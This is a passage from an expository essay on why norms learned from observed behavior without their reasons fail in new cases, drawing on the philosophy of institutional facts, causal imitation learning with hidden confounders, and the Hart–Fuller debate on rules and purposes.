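# Why norms learned without their justifications fail to extend to new situations

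## What footage shows and what makes an act permitted

A norm is a shared standard for which acts are permitted, required or forbidden in given circumstances. Children and newcomers learn norms partly by watching other people, partly by hearing the norms stated, and partly by hearing the reasons for them. Philosophers and legal scholars have long asked how much of a norm a learner can get from watching alone, and psychologists and computer scientists have since studied the question in experiments. One answer is that a learner who sees what people do but never hears why will make mistakes in new kinds of cases. This answer has serious opponents, since people plainly learn a great deal by copying. Both sides can agree that the same movement can be innocent in one setting and a crime in another, and that the difference often lies in something that footage doesn't show.

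In each of four pairs of acts, a short silent film of the permitted act could match a film of the forbidden act frame by frame.

| What the film shows | Permitted | Forbidden | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone cuts into another person's body | A surgeon operates | An attacker wounds | The patient's consent, together with the surgeon's role |
| Someone takes a bicycle from a rack and rides away | The owner leaves for home | A thief makes off with it | Ownership |
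| Someone walks into a house | A guest arrives | An intruder enters | The occupant's invitation |
| Someone stays home on Saturday | A person with no plans rests | A person who promised to come fails to | The promise |

A deciding fact, which is often invisible, makes the same movement permitted in one case and forbidden in another. In the surgery pair, a wider shot would show the gowns and lamps, which indicate the surgeon's role but not the patient's consent. A surgeon who has permission for one operation and performs another works in the same room with the same instruments, and CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, a chapter of an open American law casebook, warns that liability may arise when a contact goes beyond the scope of the consent.

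Footage can also mislead or leave out what matters in the other pairs. A host who invited an acquaintance to dinner out of duty, hoping he would decline, may greet him at the door with a sour face, but the invitation still makes him a guest rather than a trespasser. The Saturday film shows only someone reading on a sofa, and whatever makes that wrong happened on another day.

### How a movement comes to count as something more

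The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a small example of the problem, which the anthropologist Geertz (1973) retells in *The Interpretation of Cultures*. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to signal a friend. A third boy parodies the wink, perhaps after practicing at a mirror. A camera would record the same contraction each time, and Geertz calls the difference between twitch and wink "unphotographable". He also reports Ryle's remark that the winker does only one thing, which is to contract his eyelid on purpose where a public code makes doing so a signal. Because the wink is not a second act added to the contraction, a sharper camera would not capture the difference.

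In *On Brute Facts*, the philosopher Anscombe (1958) considers a customer who orders potatoes from a grocer. The grocer delivers them and sends a bill, and the customer now owes money. Anscombe argues that the debt consists in nothing beyond these events, in the context of the institution of buying and selling. Yet the events do not guarantee the debt. If the two staged the exchange for an amateur film, the customer owes nothing, even if he later eats the potatoes.

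Anscombe called the underlying events "brute" only in relation to the debt. Leaving potatoes at a house is brute in relation to supplying them, which is in turn brute in relation to being owed for them. On this account, there is no fixed layer of plain fact beneath the norms. Someone who captions a clip "man collects his bicycle" has already described much more than the movement, mainly by using the word "his", which implies ownership.

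Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, drew a firmer line between brute facts and institutional facts. Brute facts need no human institution to exist. Mount Everest, for example, has snow near its summit whatever anyone thinks. Institutional facts, such as a piece of paper being a five-dollar bill, exist only inside an institution. They arise from rules Searle called constitutive, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Smit and Buekens (2023) explain that X is the natural object, Y is its institutional description, and C is the setting in which the description holds, so that a particular line counts as the goal line during a game of football. In the bicycle example, a certain frame and pair of wheels count as Ana's property under the law of the place where she bought them.

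Searle distinguishes regulative rules from constitutive ones. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is regulative, because people could drive without it. The rules of chess are constitutive, because they make the game possible. To show how much an ordinary scene contains, he describes a man in a Paris café who orders a beer, drinks it, puts money on the table and leaves. The beer belonged to the restaurant, not the waiter, and the restaurant operated under a license from the French state. The customer owed only the listed price, even if he never saw the list. Searle calls this a "huge, invisible ontology", meaning a stock of things that exist, and argues that a description of people's outward behavior misses the structure that makes the behavior possible.

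Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, later made the same point with a dog that watches a man carry a ball across a line. The dog does not see a touchdown, although the same light reaches its eyes and its owner's. If it were trained to bark at every such crossing, it would presumably also bark at a groundskeeper carrying a ball across the line while tidying up after the game. Searle thinks the dog lacks language, or at least some way of symbolizing a status that the physical scene does not contain. People see the movement and the touchdown together, so quickly that they take the touchdown itself to be in the picture. Footage that people have labeled therefore calls for care, because the labels can contain information that came from the people rather than the footage.

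However, a thing's status is distinct from the norms that apply to it. *Understanding social norms and constitutive rules* (Brinck, 2015) illustrates this difference with a round of drinks. Someone buys a pint and declares it Mary's beer, which gives the glass a new status. Because of that status, a norm about property applies to the glass, and George should leave it alone unless Mary invites him to drink. A learner therefore has to learn both what the thing counts as and what people may do with things of that kind.

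Societies use visible signs to mark statuses. Police officers wear uniforms, married people wear rings, and owners hold deeds. Searle calls these signs status indicators and explains that people need them because nothing in the person or object itself shows the status. They help any observer, including one who has only footage, but a status and its indicator don't always occur together. Searle reports an observation by the economist Hernando de Soto that in countries such as Egypt, many people have no title deed to land that everyone around them accepts as theirs. An observer who relied on documents would class them as squatters, and one who relied on uniforms would mistake an impostor for a police officer.

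### Consent and promises

Three of the four deciding facts in the table are true because somebody decided to make them true. Philosophers call the ability to do this a normative power, a power to create or cancel requirements at will. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, remarks how strange it is that people can remove barriers to what others may do just by nodding, and put up new ones just by resolving to. Consent removes barriers; it "releases people from duties", as Dougherty (2021) puts it in the encyclopedia entry *Consent*.

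Theorists disagree about what a person must do to consent, and the answer affects whether a recording can contain consent at all. Some hold that consent is a communication, which a recording might capture. Others hold that it is a state or act of mind, so a recording can contain only evidence of it. In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, the law professor Simons takes the mental view for tort law, the law of private wrongs for which a victim can sue, though he allows that contracts may need the communication view. He tests the mental view on an escape artist who announces that anyone may punch him in the stomach at a certain time and place. An envious magician who hasn't heard the announcement happens to walk up at that moment and punches him. On the mental view, the magician has behaved badly but has not committed battery, because the escape artist was willing to be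 punched.

An act can also look permitted when it was not. Simons adapts an old American case in which a ship's passenger tells a friend that she does not want a vaccination, then stands in the line and holds out her arm. The nurse who vaccinates her is not liable, because she reasonably believed that the passenger consented. Lawyers call this apparent consent. Simons adds that the passenger was still objectively wronged, even though the nurse was not to blame. So whether an act was permitted is a separate question from whether anyone is to blame for it, and the fact that decides one may not decide the other.

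A promise can rule out acts that were previously permitted. *Promises, reasons, and normative powers* (2010), a chapter in the philosophy of action, adopts the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's definition, on which to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation by that very communication. The obligation then persists even when nobody is thinking about it. In Searle's example, a promise to do something next week still binds while both parties are asleep.

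Why promises bind is less settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that promising is a normative power, by which promisors obligate themselves directly. Rival views base the obligation on a social convention or on the expectations that the promise creates in the other person. The difference doesn't matter on an ordinary Saturday, but it may matter if the friend has forgotten the invitation and expects nobody. If the norm exists to protect people's expectations, there seems to be nothing left to protect, but if the promise binds by its own power, it still binds until the friend releases the promisor. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and on the words "keep your promises", yet disagree about whether this promise still binds.

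### The missing fact and the missing reason

The forgotten invitation involves a different kind of ignorance from that of someone watching a stranger at a bicycle rack. A learner can have either kind, and each needs a different remedy.

The watcher at the rack has a fact gap, meaning she does not know whether the deciding fact holds in this case. She may understand property well and still not know whose bicycle it is. She can close the gap with more information, by asking or looking up the frame number, or she can settle for clues such as a key, which shift the odds by a calculable amount.

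A learner with a reason gap does not know which facts matter or why. For example, a learner might see a thousand clips from bicycle racks, each marked "allowed" or "forbidden". In every allowed clip, the owner opens the lock with a key, and in every forbidden clip, a thief cuts it. Owning the bicycle and having a key are then confounded features, meaning that they always occur together in the examples, so the learner cannot tell which one matters. If it settles on the key, it will judge that an owner who has lost her key may not cut her own lock, and that a thief with a copied key may take the bicycle. Telling it who owns the bicycle does not help, because the clips gave it no reason to judge by ownership rather than by the key.

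Stating the rule would correct the mistake about the key. A rule here is a norm stated as a type of act and its conditions, without its reasons, such as "do not take a bicycle that you do not own." It leaves out the norm's purpose, which is the good the norm protects or the harm it prevents. For bicycles, the purpose is roughly to let people count on having the use of their things and a say in who else uses them. A norm's justification consists of the deciding facts and the purpose that makes those facts matter.

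The lack of a purpose starts to matter in extension, the application of a learned norm to a case unlike those it was learned from. For example, the rule against taking a bicycle one does not own forbids riding a shared bicycle from a city hire scheme. The rider does nothing wrong, because the company has agreed in advance to let anyone who pays take one. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose does not, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose does cover. This rule is also under-inclusive, because it does not forbid an owner from hiring out his bicycle for a week and secretly taking it back before the week is over.

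An abandoned bicycle raises another difficulty, since there may be no owner left to wrong. Theft in English criminal law requires dishonesty. Under *Theft Act Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for England and Wales, a taker is not dishonest if he believes that reasonable steps would not turn up the owner, that he has a legal right to the property, or that the owner would agree if they knew. Theft also requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently, so someone who means to bring the bicycle back does not commit theft, although riding it away without consent is a separate and lesser offense.

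Someone might take a stranger's bicycle to fetch help for an injured person. Most people would accept this, but on either of two grounds. One is that the owner would surely have said yes. Simons calls this presumed consent, and the draft American rule he quotes protects the actor only where there is "no reason to believe" that the person would have refused. The other is that the injury outweighs the owner's claim to the bicycle for half an hour, which is closer to the defense of necessity that the casebook lists separately from consent. Both grounds permit taking the bicycle until the rider knows that this particular owner would refuse. Presumed consent then no longer applies, but necessity still may. A learner that had memorized "emergencies are an exception" would have no way of telling that the owner's refusal might matter.

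One could keep adding rules for hire schemes, abandoned goods and emergencies, as legal systems do, though lawyers dispute how far a judge may look past a rule's text to its purpose. Anscombe argues that such a list can never be complete, because for any special circumstance that changes what an act amounts to, one can imagine another that changes it back. Not every unusual circumstance changes what an act amounts to, however. A customer who loses all his goods and lands in prison through no fault of his own cannot pay the grocer but still owes the money, whereas a customer who was acting in a film never owed it. Both circumstances are rare and look relevant, so a learner needs some grasp of what debts are to tell which one affects whether the customer owes money.

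Anscombe also provides the other side's best argument when she says that there is ordinarily no need to look for special contexts, because ordinarily there are none. A learner with a crude rule about bicycles would nearly always be right. How much the reason gap matters in practice depends on how often unusual cases occur, how serious mistakes in them are, and whether examples or further rules can cover enough of them.

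These questions have become practical because engineers now train machines on large amounts of recorded human activity. Language models learn first from text that people wrote. Some developers of software agents record people working on their computers, and robotics groups collect video of household chores and recordings of operators steering a robot's arms by hand. A recorded example of behavior from which a person or machine learns is called a demonstration. A demonstration of someone wheeling a bicycle into a hallway doesn't show whose bicycle it is. Text can be more informative because people often write down their reasons along with what they did. Developers can also add reasons later through fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The hard test for any of these systems is an out-of-distribution case, one that differs in kind from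 the training cases. An apartment building's communal storage room would be such a case for a robot that learned to tidy in homes where every bicycle in the hallway belonged to the family.

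## Why watching behavior leaves the norm undetermined

A robot trained by imitation learning on thousands of recordings of people at home can become very good at predicting what people do there. In the simplest form of imitation learning, behavioral cloning, the learner receives recorded scenes, each paired with the act that followed, and learns to predict the act from the scene. It estimates only how likely each act is given the recorded scene, so if the fact that decided the act is missing from the scenes, more recordings of the same kind do not supply it.

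Let s be the scene as the camera records it, a the act, and c the hidden fact, such as whose bicycle it is. The person on film knows c and acts on it, so the behavior behind the film is P(a | s, c), the probability of the act given both the scene and the fact. The learner never sees c. It can learn only P(a | s), which is an average:

P(a | s) = Σ_c P(c | s) × P(a | s, c)

To compute this average, one multiplies how often each value of the hidden fact occurs in such scenes by how often people do a when the fact has that value, then adds the results. Roboticists use it to describe how far a student falls short of a better-informed teacher, as in *Racing the Clock* (2026), a paper on robots that search for objects. More clips make the estimate of the average more precise, but they don't show the separate frequencies that produced it, just as repeatedly weighing a closed crate of apples and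 pears doesn't tell you how many pears are inside.

### A rack of 20 bicycles

Suppose a rack holds 20 bicycles, and everyone who comes to it owns exactly one of them. People take their own bicycle 97% of the time and steal one of the other 19 at random 3% of the time. A film of the rack shows people taking bicycles but not who owns which one. Taking a bicycle looks normal on film because it is normal for the 97% of takers who own the bicycle they take.

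The film shows someone taking bicycle 7 on 1 in 20 visits to the rack. Its owner makes 1 in 20 of the visits and takes it on 97% of them, which contributes 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0485. Other people make the remaining 19 in 20 visits and steal bicycle 7 with probability 0.03 ÷ 19 each time, which contributes 0.95 × 0.03 ÷ 19 = 0.0015. These add up to 0.05, and the total is the same for every bicycle on the rack.

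A perfect imitator that owns one of the 20 bicycles at the rack would pick each with probability 1 in 20, as the film shows. It would therefore take someone else's bicycle 95% of the time, while the people it copied did so 3% of the time. Telling the agent which bicycle is its own would not help by itself, since ownership does not appear in P(a | s).

Real footage usually contains some evidence of the hidden fact. Suppose the camera can see how each person opens the lock, and that 95% of owners and 5% of thieves use a key. The numbers for 10,000 filmed takers are as follows.

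| | Uses a key | Uses no key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 9,215 | 485 | 9,700 |
| Thieves | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| All takers | 9,230 | 770 | 10,000 |

The probability that a taker is an owner is 9,215 ÷ 9,230, or about 99.8%, with a key and 485 ÷ 770, or about 63%, without one. Thieves are 19 times as likely as owners to force a lock, but owners outnumber thieves by more than 32 to 1, so most of the people who force a lock on this film are taking their own bicycles.

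### Two towns with the same film

The calculation so far applies to a learner that already knows the norm and has to work out only the facts. A learner that has to work out the norm as well is worse off. In a hypothetical town called Alton, anyone may take any bicycle, but people take their own 97% of the time because the saddle is at the right height and they remember where they left it. In a second town, Burton, people may take only their own, and 97% of takers comply. Habits with keys are the same in both towns.

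The two towns then have the same P(c | s) and the same P(a | s, c), so they produce the same film. By Bayes' rule, a learner should multiply its initial odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give the evidence. Here that ratio is 1, so a learner that starts out thinking "taking is allowed" and "taking your own is allowed" are equally likely will still think so after a million clips.

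Without the keys, the film doesn't even show how often people take their own bicycles. Let p be the share who do. The chance of seeing bicycle 7 leave is (1/20) × p + (19/20) × (1 − p)/19, which equals 1/20 whatever p is. The statistics about which bicycles leave the rack would therefore be the same whether everyone in town took their own bicycle or took one at random.

Alton and Burton would differ in other ways. Nobody in Alton would have grounds to shout at a taker, and people there would have less reason to buy locks. But a learner cannot determine which norm holds from the acts of taking alone, and has to rely on other evidence or prior assumptions.

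### When the demonstrator sees more than the learner

Imitation learning researchers have studied the same difficulty in driving, games and simulated robots. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film highway traffic. The drones record the cars' positions and speeds but miss the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind uses. In a toy version where every variable has two values, the driver always responds correctly to the traffic and the light together and scores 1. Without the light in the record, the driver seems to choose at random, accelerating half the time. A learner that reproduces this pattern perfectly scores 0.5, and no policy based on the traffic alone would score higher, because the traffic carries no information about the light. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*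 (2026) uses the same driving case as a standard example of how behavioral cloning can fall short of the expert.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, given a diagram of what causes what, copying works if and only if the learner can see some set of facts that, once fixed, leaves no link between the demonstrator's choice and the result except the choice's own effect. A learner could do without seeing the tail light if drivers reacted to it out of habit and it made no difference to how well the drive went. Ownership at the rack is a problem for the learner because it both guides what honest people do and determines whether what they do is right. The fact that determines whether an act is right will generally cause this problem wherever people mostly respect the norm, unless something visible stands in for it.

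Even when the diagram alone rules out imitation under the theorem, the frequencies in the data sometimes make it possible, and Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm for finding such cases. They also show that using more observations can make imitation worse. In an experiment with highway data, a learner that used only the speed of the car in front matched the driver's results almost exactly. A learner that also used the braking of a car on the left did much worse, because the hidden weather affected both that braking and the result.

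A different mistake arises once the learner begins to act. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize, so a model trained on the expert's choices correctly predicts a prize in whatever box the expert opens. When the model has to choose without the expert's information, it picks a box at random, applies the same statistics to its own choice, and predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion and treat it as separate from confounding in the recorded observations.

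If the model at the rack fell into self-delusion, it would take bicycle 7 at random and then calculate a 97% probability that the bicycle is its own, because 97% of the people filmed taking bicycle 7 owned it. The true figure is still 5%. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own acts as interventions, which give information about their effects but not about the hidden facts that preceded them. This brings the estimate back to 5%, but the model still does not know whose bicycle it has.

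Sometimes a learner can discover the hidden fact while acting. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested this on a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole session. The expert knows which one, but the learner has to work it out from a signal after each pull, sometimes false, about whether the lever was right. Learners that practiced in the game during training came to match the expert whenever the signals carried any information. Learners trained only on recordings succeeded at some settings, but at others they picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, and after 2,000 rounds of feedback they were still right only one time in five. They treated their own first guess as if the expert had made it. When the signal was false exactly half the time, no method could work.

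The result holds only if the hidden fact stays fixed, later observations reveal it, and early mistakes can be repaired. A norm about bicycles may meet the first two conditions if owners complain. It does badly on the third, because taking a stranger's bicycle to find out whether anyone objects already breaks the norm.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly tried to recover hidden facts or to stop them from misleading the learner. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, 2025) separate facts that the expert sees and the learner doesn't from noise that neither sees, and use the earlier part of each recording to correct for both. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis that develops the same distinction, explains that this history can reveal something about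 the facts the expert could see. For example, if a camera recorded someone parking a bicycle in the morning, the footage is evidence that the bicycle they collect at night is their own.

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) worked with simulated robots in mazes. In one example, a hidden wind disturbs both an ant-like robot's compass and its path. A naive learner learns that the expert turns right when the compass points east, although a gust caused both. When the wind changes, the learner turns into walls. Methods that ignored the causal structure almost never succeeded, while the paper's two new methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. The new methods used a causal diagram to identify which readings to ignore, applying a test for sequences of acts from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor,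 Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022). Drawing such a diagram for a norm would require someone who already knew which facts matter.

*RAIL* (2026), a paper on teachers and students in simulated tasks, includes a control experiment that defenders of copying can cite. Four imitation methods had failed when the teacher saw more than the student. When both had the same information, all four methods matched or came close to the teacher in each of four environments, which suggests that copying itself had not caused the failures. But the students still faced the tasks they had trained on, so the experiment tests the effect of missing information and provides little evidence about new kinds of cases.

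When the student cannot infer the fact even from the history, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) suggests adding sensors or teaching the student a response that is safe either way. At a bicycle rack, the safe response would be to leave every bicycle alone, but then a robot sent by its owner to fetch one could not do so.

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, examines systems that first predict a future scene and then choose the act that goes with it. Given unlimited recordings and perfect training, such a system ends up with the same P(a | s) as plain cloning, which predicts only the next act, because averaging over the predicted futures recovers the original average. Video training may still have practical advantages, such as learning from fewer demonstrations, but these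 only help the learner reach the same average sooner.

### Preferences behind the acts

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want to achieve by working back from their behavior to a reward function, which scores how good each act or outcome is. Typically, several reward functions fit the same behavior, even under a fixed assumption about how people turn rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure this ambiguity for the most common assumptions and work out how wrong an assumption can be before it leads to false conclusions.

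Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that doesn't know how rational people are. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior, with all its biases and mistakes. The learner knows the person's behavior perfectly and has to work out which reward function and planner produced it. Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is.

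For example, suppose a woman takes her own bicycle home every evening. She may want her own bicycle and be competent at getting it. She may want to steal one but be so bad at stealing that she takes her own every time. Or she may want nothing and simply move in this way. All three accounts perfectly predict what she does each evening.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest account of behavior does not help identify the norm. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. An account in which people want nothing is among the simplest. Two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, turn a sensible account into its opposite, so the competent owner and the hopeless thief are about equally simple. The sensible account is probably longer than the one in which people want nothing, since it has to describe human biases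 in detail, but they argue for this informally and label it a conjecture. The measure also depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a reasonable one.

People still judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they reason, and that these "normative assumptions" do not come from observation. The theorem therefore shows only that a learner cannot infer aims from behavior and a preference for simplicity alone. An actual learner that starts with even a few of the shared assumptions may do much better.

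Preferences also differ from norms, and the theorem does not address this difference. A thief may want a bicycle and know that he is not allowed to take it. A learner that knew everyone's preferences exactly would still have to find out which of them the norm allows people to act on.

### Protests, speech, traces and questions

Film of a real street shows people taking bicycles, but it also shows owners running after thieves and friends talking. A robot on the street could also ask someone. Each of these extra sources can help a robot learn whose bicycle it is or why that matters.

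Protests can help a learner tell Alton from Burton. If an owner is present and objects at one theft in ten, the 10,000 clips from Burton contain 30 protests, and Alton's should contain almost none. A learner that can recognize an objection has good evidence against "anyone may take any bicycle". This evidence is scarcer where people behave well. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), a paper on software agents, warns that learning from signs of violation is difficult, if not impossible, when agents mostly comply.

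The larger difficulty is that a protest shows that something in a clip was wrong but not what it was. Owners can protest only when they see the bicycle being taken, so thirty protests also fit the rule "do not take a bicycle while its owner is watching", which does not forbid stealing one when the owner isn't watching.

A learner can infer different things from a protest depending on what it already knows. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine!*, built a robot that clears objects from a table and learns about ownership from the people around it. If the robot already has the rule against throwing away owned objects, and someone stops it from throwing away a cup, it can raise its estimate that somebody owns the cup, provided no other rule would explain the interruption. If the robot instead knows who owns what, it can use interruptions to work out the rule. A protest thus narrows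 the fact gap for a learner that has the rule and part of the reason gap for a learner that has the facts, but a learner with neither must guess at both.

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* proposes to learn from compliant agents instead. Suppose someone late for a train walks past 19 unlocked bicycles to reach her own. A norm against taking other people's bicycles would explain the detour, but so would a bad knee if her own saddle is set to the right height for it. The inference depends on how accurately the learner understands what she wanted, which brings back the problem of preferences.

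Words can convey more than shouts. Tan and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" They identify three pieces of information in this objection: the mug belongs to Casey, the robot should leave it, and it should leave it because it belongs to Casey. The first supplies the missing fact about this mug. The third supplies part of the missing reason, since it identifies ownership as what matters, rather than other features such as the mug's color or its place on the desk.

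The remark still doesn't give the norm's purpose, so the robot can't tell from it whether it may move Casey's mug out of the way of a leaking pipe. Speakers also leave a great deal unsaid. Tan and colleagues give the example "Don't touch my stuff!", which may mean only "while I'm using it". Their robot allows for the possibility that an instruction may be too broad and narrows it to fit the examples it has seen, which works for exceptions it has already met.

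Visible clues such as keys, uniforms and name tags narrow the gap between what the learner sees and what the expert knew, sometimes almost to nothing. Tan and colleagues' robot predicted an object's owner from its position, its color and when each person last handled it. Ortega and colleagues note that some observations are rich enough to effectively contain the hidden fact, in which case the learner sees nearly everything the expert saw. This is probably the best reason for optimism about learning from video, since a long recording of a household contains many clues about who owns what.

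The same trace can indicate different things in different places, though. At the original rack, 63% of takers without a key were owners. At a rack where 30% of takers are thieves, with the same habits about keys, the figure is (0.70 × 0.05) ÷ (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95), or about 11%, even though clips from the two racks could be identical. The compass in the maze misled its learner in a similar way, since a change in the hidden wind changed what the reading indicated. Even a highly reliable trace does not narrow the reason gap, because the learner may still think the key itself is what matters.

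Asking the right person can close the fact gap at once, without any theft. In principle, experiment can be just as efficient. Yu constructs a family of two-action environments in which a single well-chosen trial guarantees the better choice, while no amount of recorded behavior does. But the learner in that proof knows from the start what counts as a good result, and the trial only reveals which action produces it. Someone learning a norm is still trying to find out what counts as good. Trying an act shows its consequences, but these often don't reveal whether the act was allowed.

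Asking questions has a similar limit, because a learner has to know what to ask. One that has decided that keys are what matter will ask whether the taker has a key. It could ask "why?" instead, and a good answer might narrow the reason gap more than any other evidence. But both sides of the dispute can agree that the learner would then be learning from being told, not from watching.

### What a proof can settle

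The formal results show that some differences between norms do not affect the recorded actions, and that collecting more of the same recordings cannot reveal those differences. They do not show how common such cases are. Zhang and colleagues built their toy highway so that the visible traffic carries no information about the tail light, whereas real scenes usually carry some. How much a given learner loses on a given street therefore has to be measured.

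The results also do not show that hearing reasons is the solution. If every clip were labeled with the owner's name, a learner who was also given the rule "take only your own" would pick the right bicycle at the rack every time, without any idea of what property is for. Mathematically, a label, a rule and a reason are all further information, and any of them can settle the choice between Alton and Burton.

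A new kind of case is harder, even for a learner with complete labels. However well the learner knows P(a | s, c), the recordings place no limit on P(a | s′, c), where s′ is a scene unlike any recorded, unless some assumption connects the old scenes with the new one. The norm's purpose, resemblance to earlier cases, or an additional rule could provide that connection, and the proofs don't favor any of the three. For example, a learner with ten thousand clips from private bicycle racks, each labeled with the owner's name, still can't determine from them whether a passerby may ride off on a hire company's bicycle.

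## Arguments from law about text, purpose and precedent

Judges sometimes have to apply a rule to a case its writer never considered, such as whether a passerby may ride off on a hire company's bicycle. They can go by the rule's words, its purpose, or the case's similarity to ones already decided. Lawyers have argued about these methods for centuries. Legal records are useful for studying how norms extend to new situations because courts often publish their reasons with their decisions, which lets readers examine what the reasons add.

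### The park and the railway station

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart concluded that a general word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A judge can apply the rule to cases in the core without considering what it ought to cover, but has to consider this when deciding cases in the penumbra.

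Looking for features that past cases share doesn't solve his problem. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) supposes that every past case concerned something with four wheels that carries people on land. Judges who took those features as the definition of a vehicle would let helicopters land in the park and keep wheelchairs out. The four wheels are a confounded feature, like the key at the bicycle rack.

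The Harvard law professor Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that purpose matters in the core as well. He argued that we exclude a noisy car without hesitation because it would defeat any purpose we might give the rule, such as keeping the park quiet or strollers safe. He then asked about a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. Neighbors who find it ugly invoke the rule against vehicles. The truck clearly seems to be a vehicle, but on its pedestal it would neither disturb the quiet nor endanger strollers.

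Fuller's other example is a statute that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest two men under it. One is a passenger who was sitting upright and gently snoring at 3 a.m. while he waited for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. A judge who follows the text must fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket. The statute's purpose, as Fuller imagines it, is to stop people from using the benches as beds while tired passengers stand. Following that purpose, the judge would release the passenger and fine the other man.

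Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers the station the better example because the snoring passenger was clearly asleep, so the rule's text conflicts with its purpose. Someone might say that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, in which case text and purpose agree.

Courts have decided real cases of the same kind. In 1868 the US Supreme Court held that a statute against obstructing the mail did not cover an officer who arrested a mail carrier. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to decide whether a man who had murdered his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. Schauer points out that the majority and the dissent agreed that the statute, read literally, gave the murderer the property. They disagreed about whether to follow it, and the majority chose not to.

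Schauer thinks Fuller went too far in suggesting that the words of a rule have no settled meaning until one knows its purpose. The memorial truck is a puzzle only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have thought of invoking the rule. A learner who knows only the text will therefore correctly exclude cars and allow poppies.

By 1983, Schauer reports, Hart had come to accept that a legal system could define a rule's core by purpose or intention instead of ordinary meaning, which might well allow the memorial. He still denied that every legal system must do so. Hart and Fuller also seem to have disagreed about what judges actually do. Experiments have since tested how people apply the vehicles rule.

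### Finding the purpose, and acting on it

Fuller's explanation of the easy cases also shows why other cases are hard. A noisy car is an easy case because banning it protects both quiet and safety. A silent electric cart going at 30 miles an hour wouldn't disturb the quiet but could injure someone, while a parked ice-cream van with its chimes on would disturb the quiet without endangering anyone. Someone who knows only one of the two purposes will get one of these cases wrong, and the text doesn't reveal which purpose the rule was meant to serve.

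Courts can get the purpose wrong too. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), the Supreme Court allowed a church to hire a pastor from abroad despite a statute that prohibited paying foreign workers' passage. The Court relied partly on the statute's history, and scholars whom Schauer cites still disagree about whether it read that history correctly.

Purposes also come at several levels, so "follow the purpose" can mean different things depending on which level one chooses. The rule about vehicles serves safety in the park, and Fuller thought that law as a whole serves the reasonable regulation of human conduct. Schauer suspects that Fuller would have let a judge set aside both the text and the immediate purpose of a rule if together they produced a bad enough result. Hart would almost certainly have objected to this.

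Someone who has correctly identified a rule's purpose may still not be free to act on it in every case. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) compares two ways of correcting a restaurant's rule against dogs. The rule is over-inclusive if it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive if it lets in a bear. An official who admits the guide dog seems to claim less power than one who turns away the bear, because turning away the bear applies the rule to something it doesn't mention. Likewise, in Fuller's example, a judge who releases the passenger only declines to punish him, while a judge who fines the man with the blanket punishes him for something that the statute, as written, did not forbid.

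Schauer is cautious about this asymmetry, which assumes that wrongly using official power is worse than wrongly failing to use it. He also notes that lawmakers may have left a case out deliberately. A learner who finds a gap between a rule's text and its purpose can't always tell whether lawmakers intended it.

Lawmakers could avoid the problem by writing more detailed rules, with exceptions for memorials, guide dogs and delayed passengers. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that no amount of precision rules out future vagueness, because even an exact term may not settle a case that nobody foresaw. His contemporary J. L. Austin gave the example of a bird that meets every criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Schauer separates this difficulty from the one raised by the ban on sleeping in the station, where the word "sleep" is clear but the law gives a poor result. Better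 definitions would not help the delayed passenger. An exception for people with tickets would, but it would also cover the man with the blanket if he had bought one.

### The case for following the text anyway

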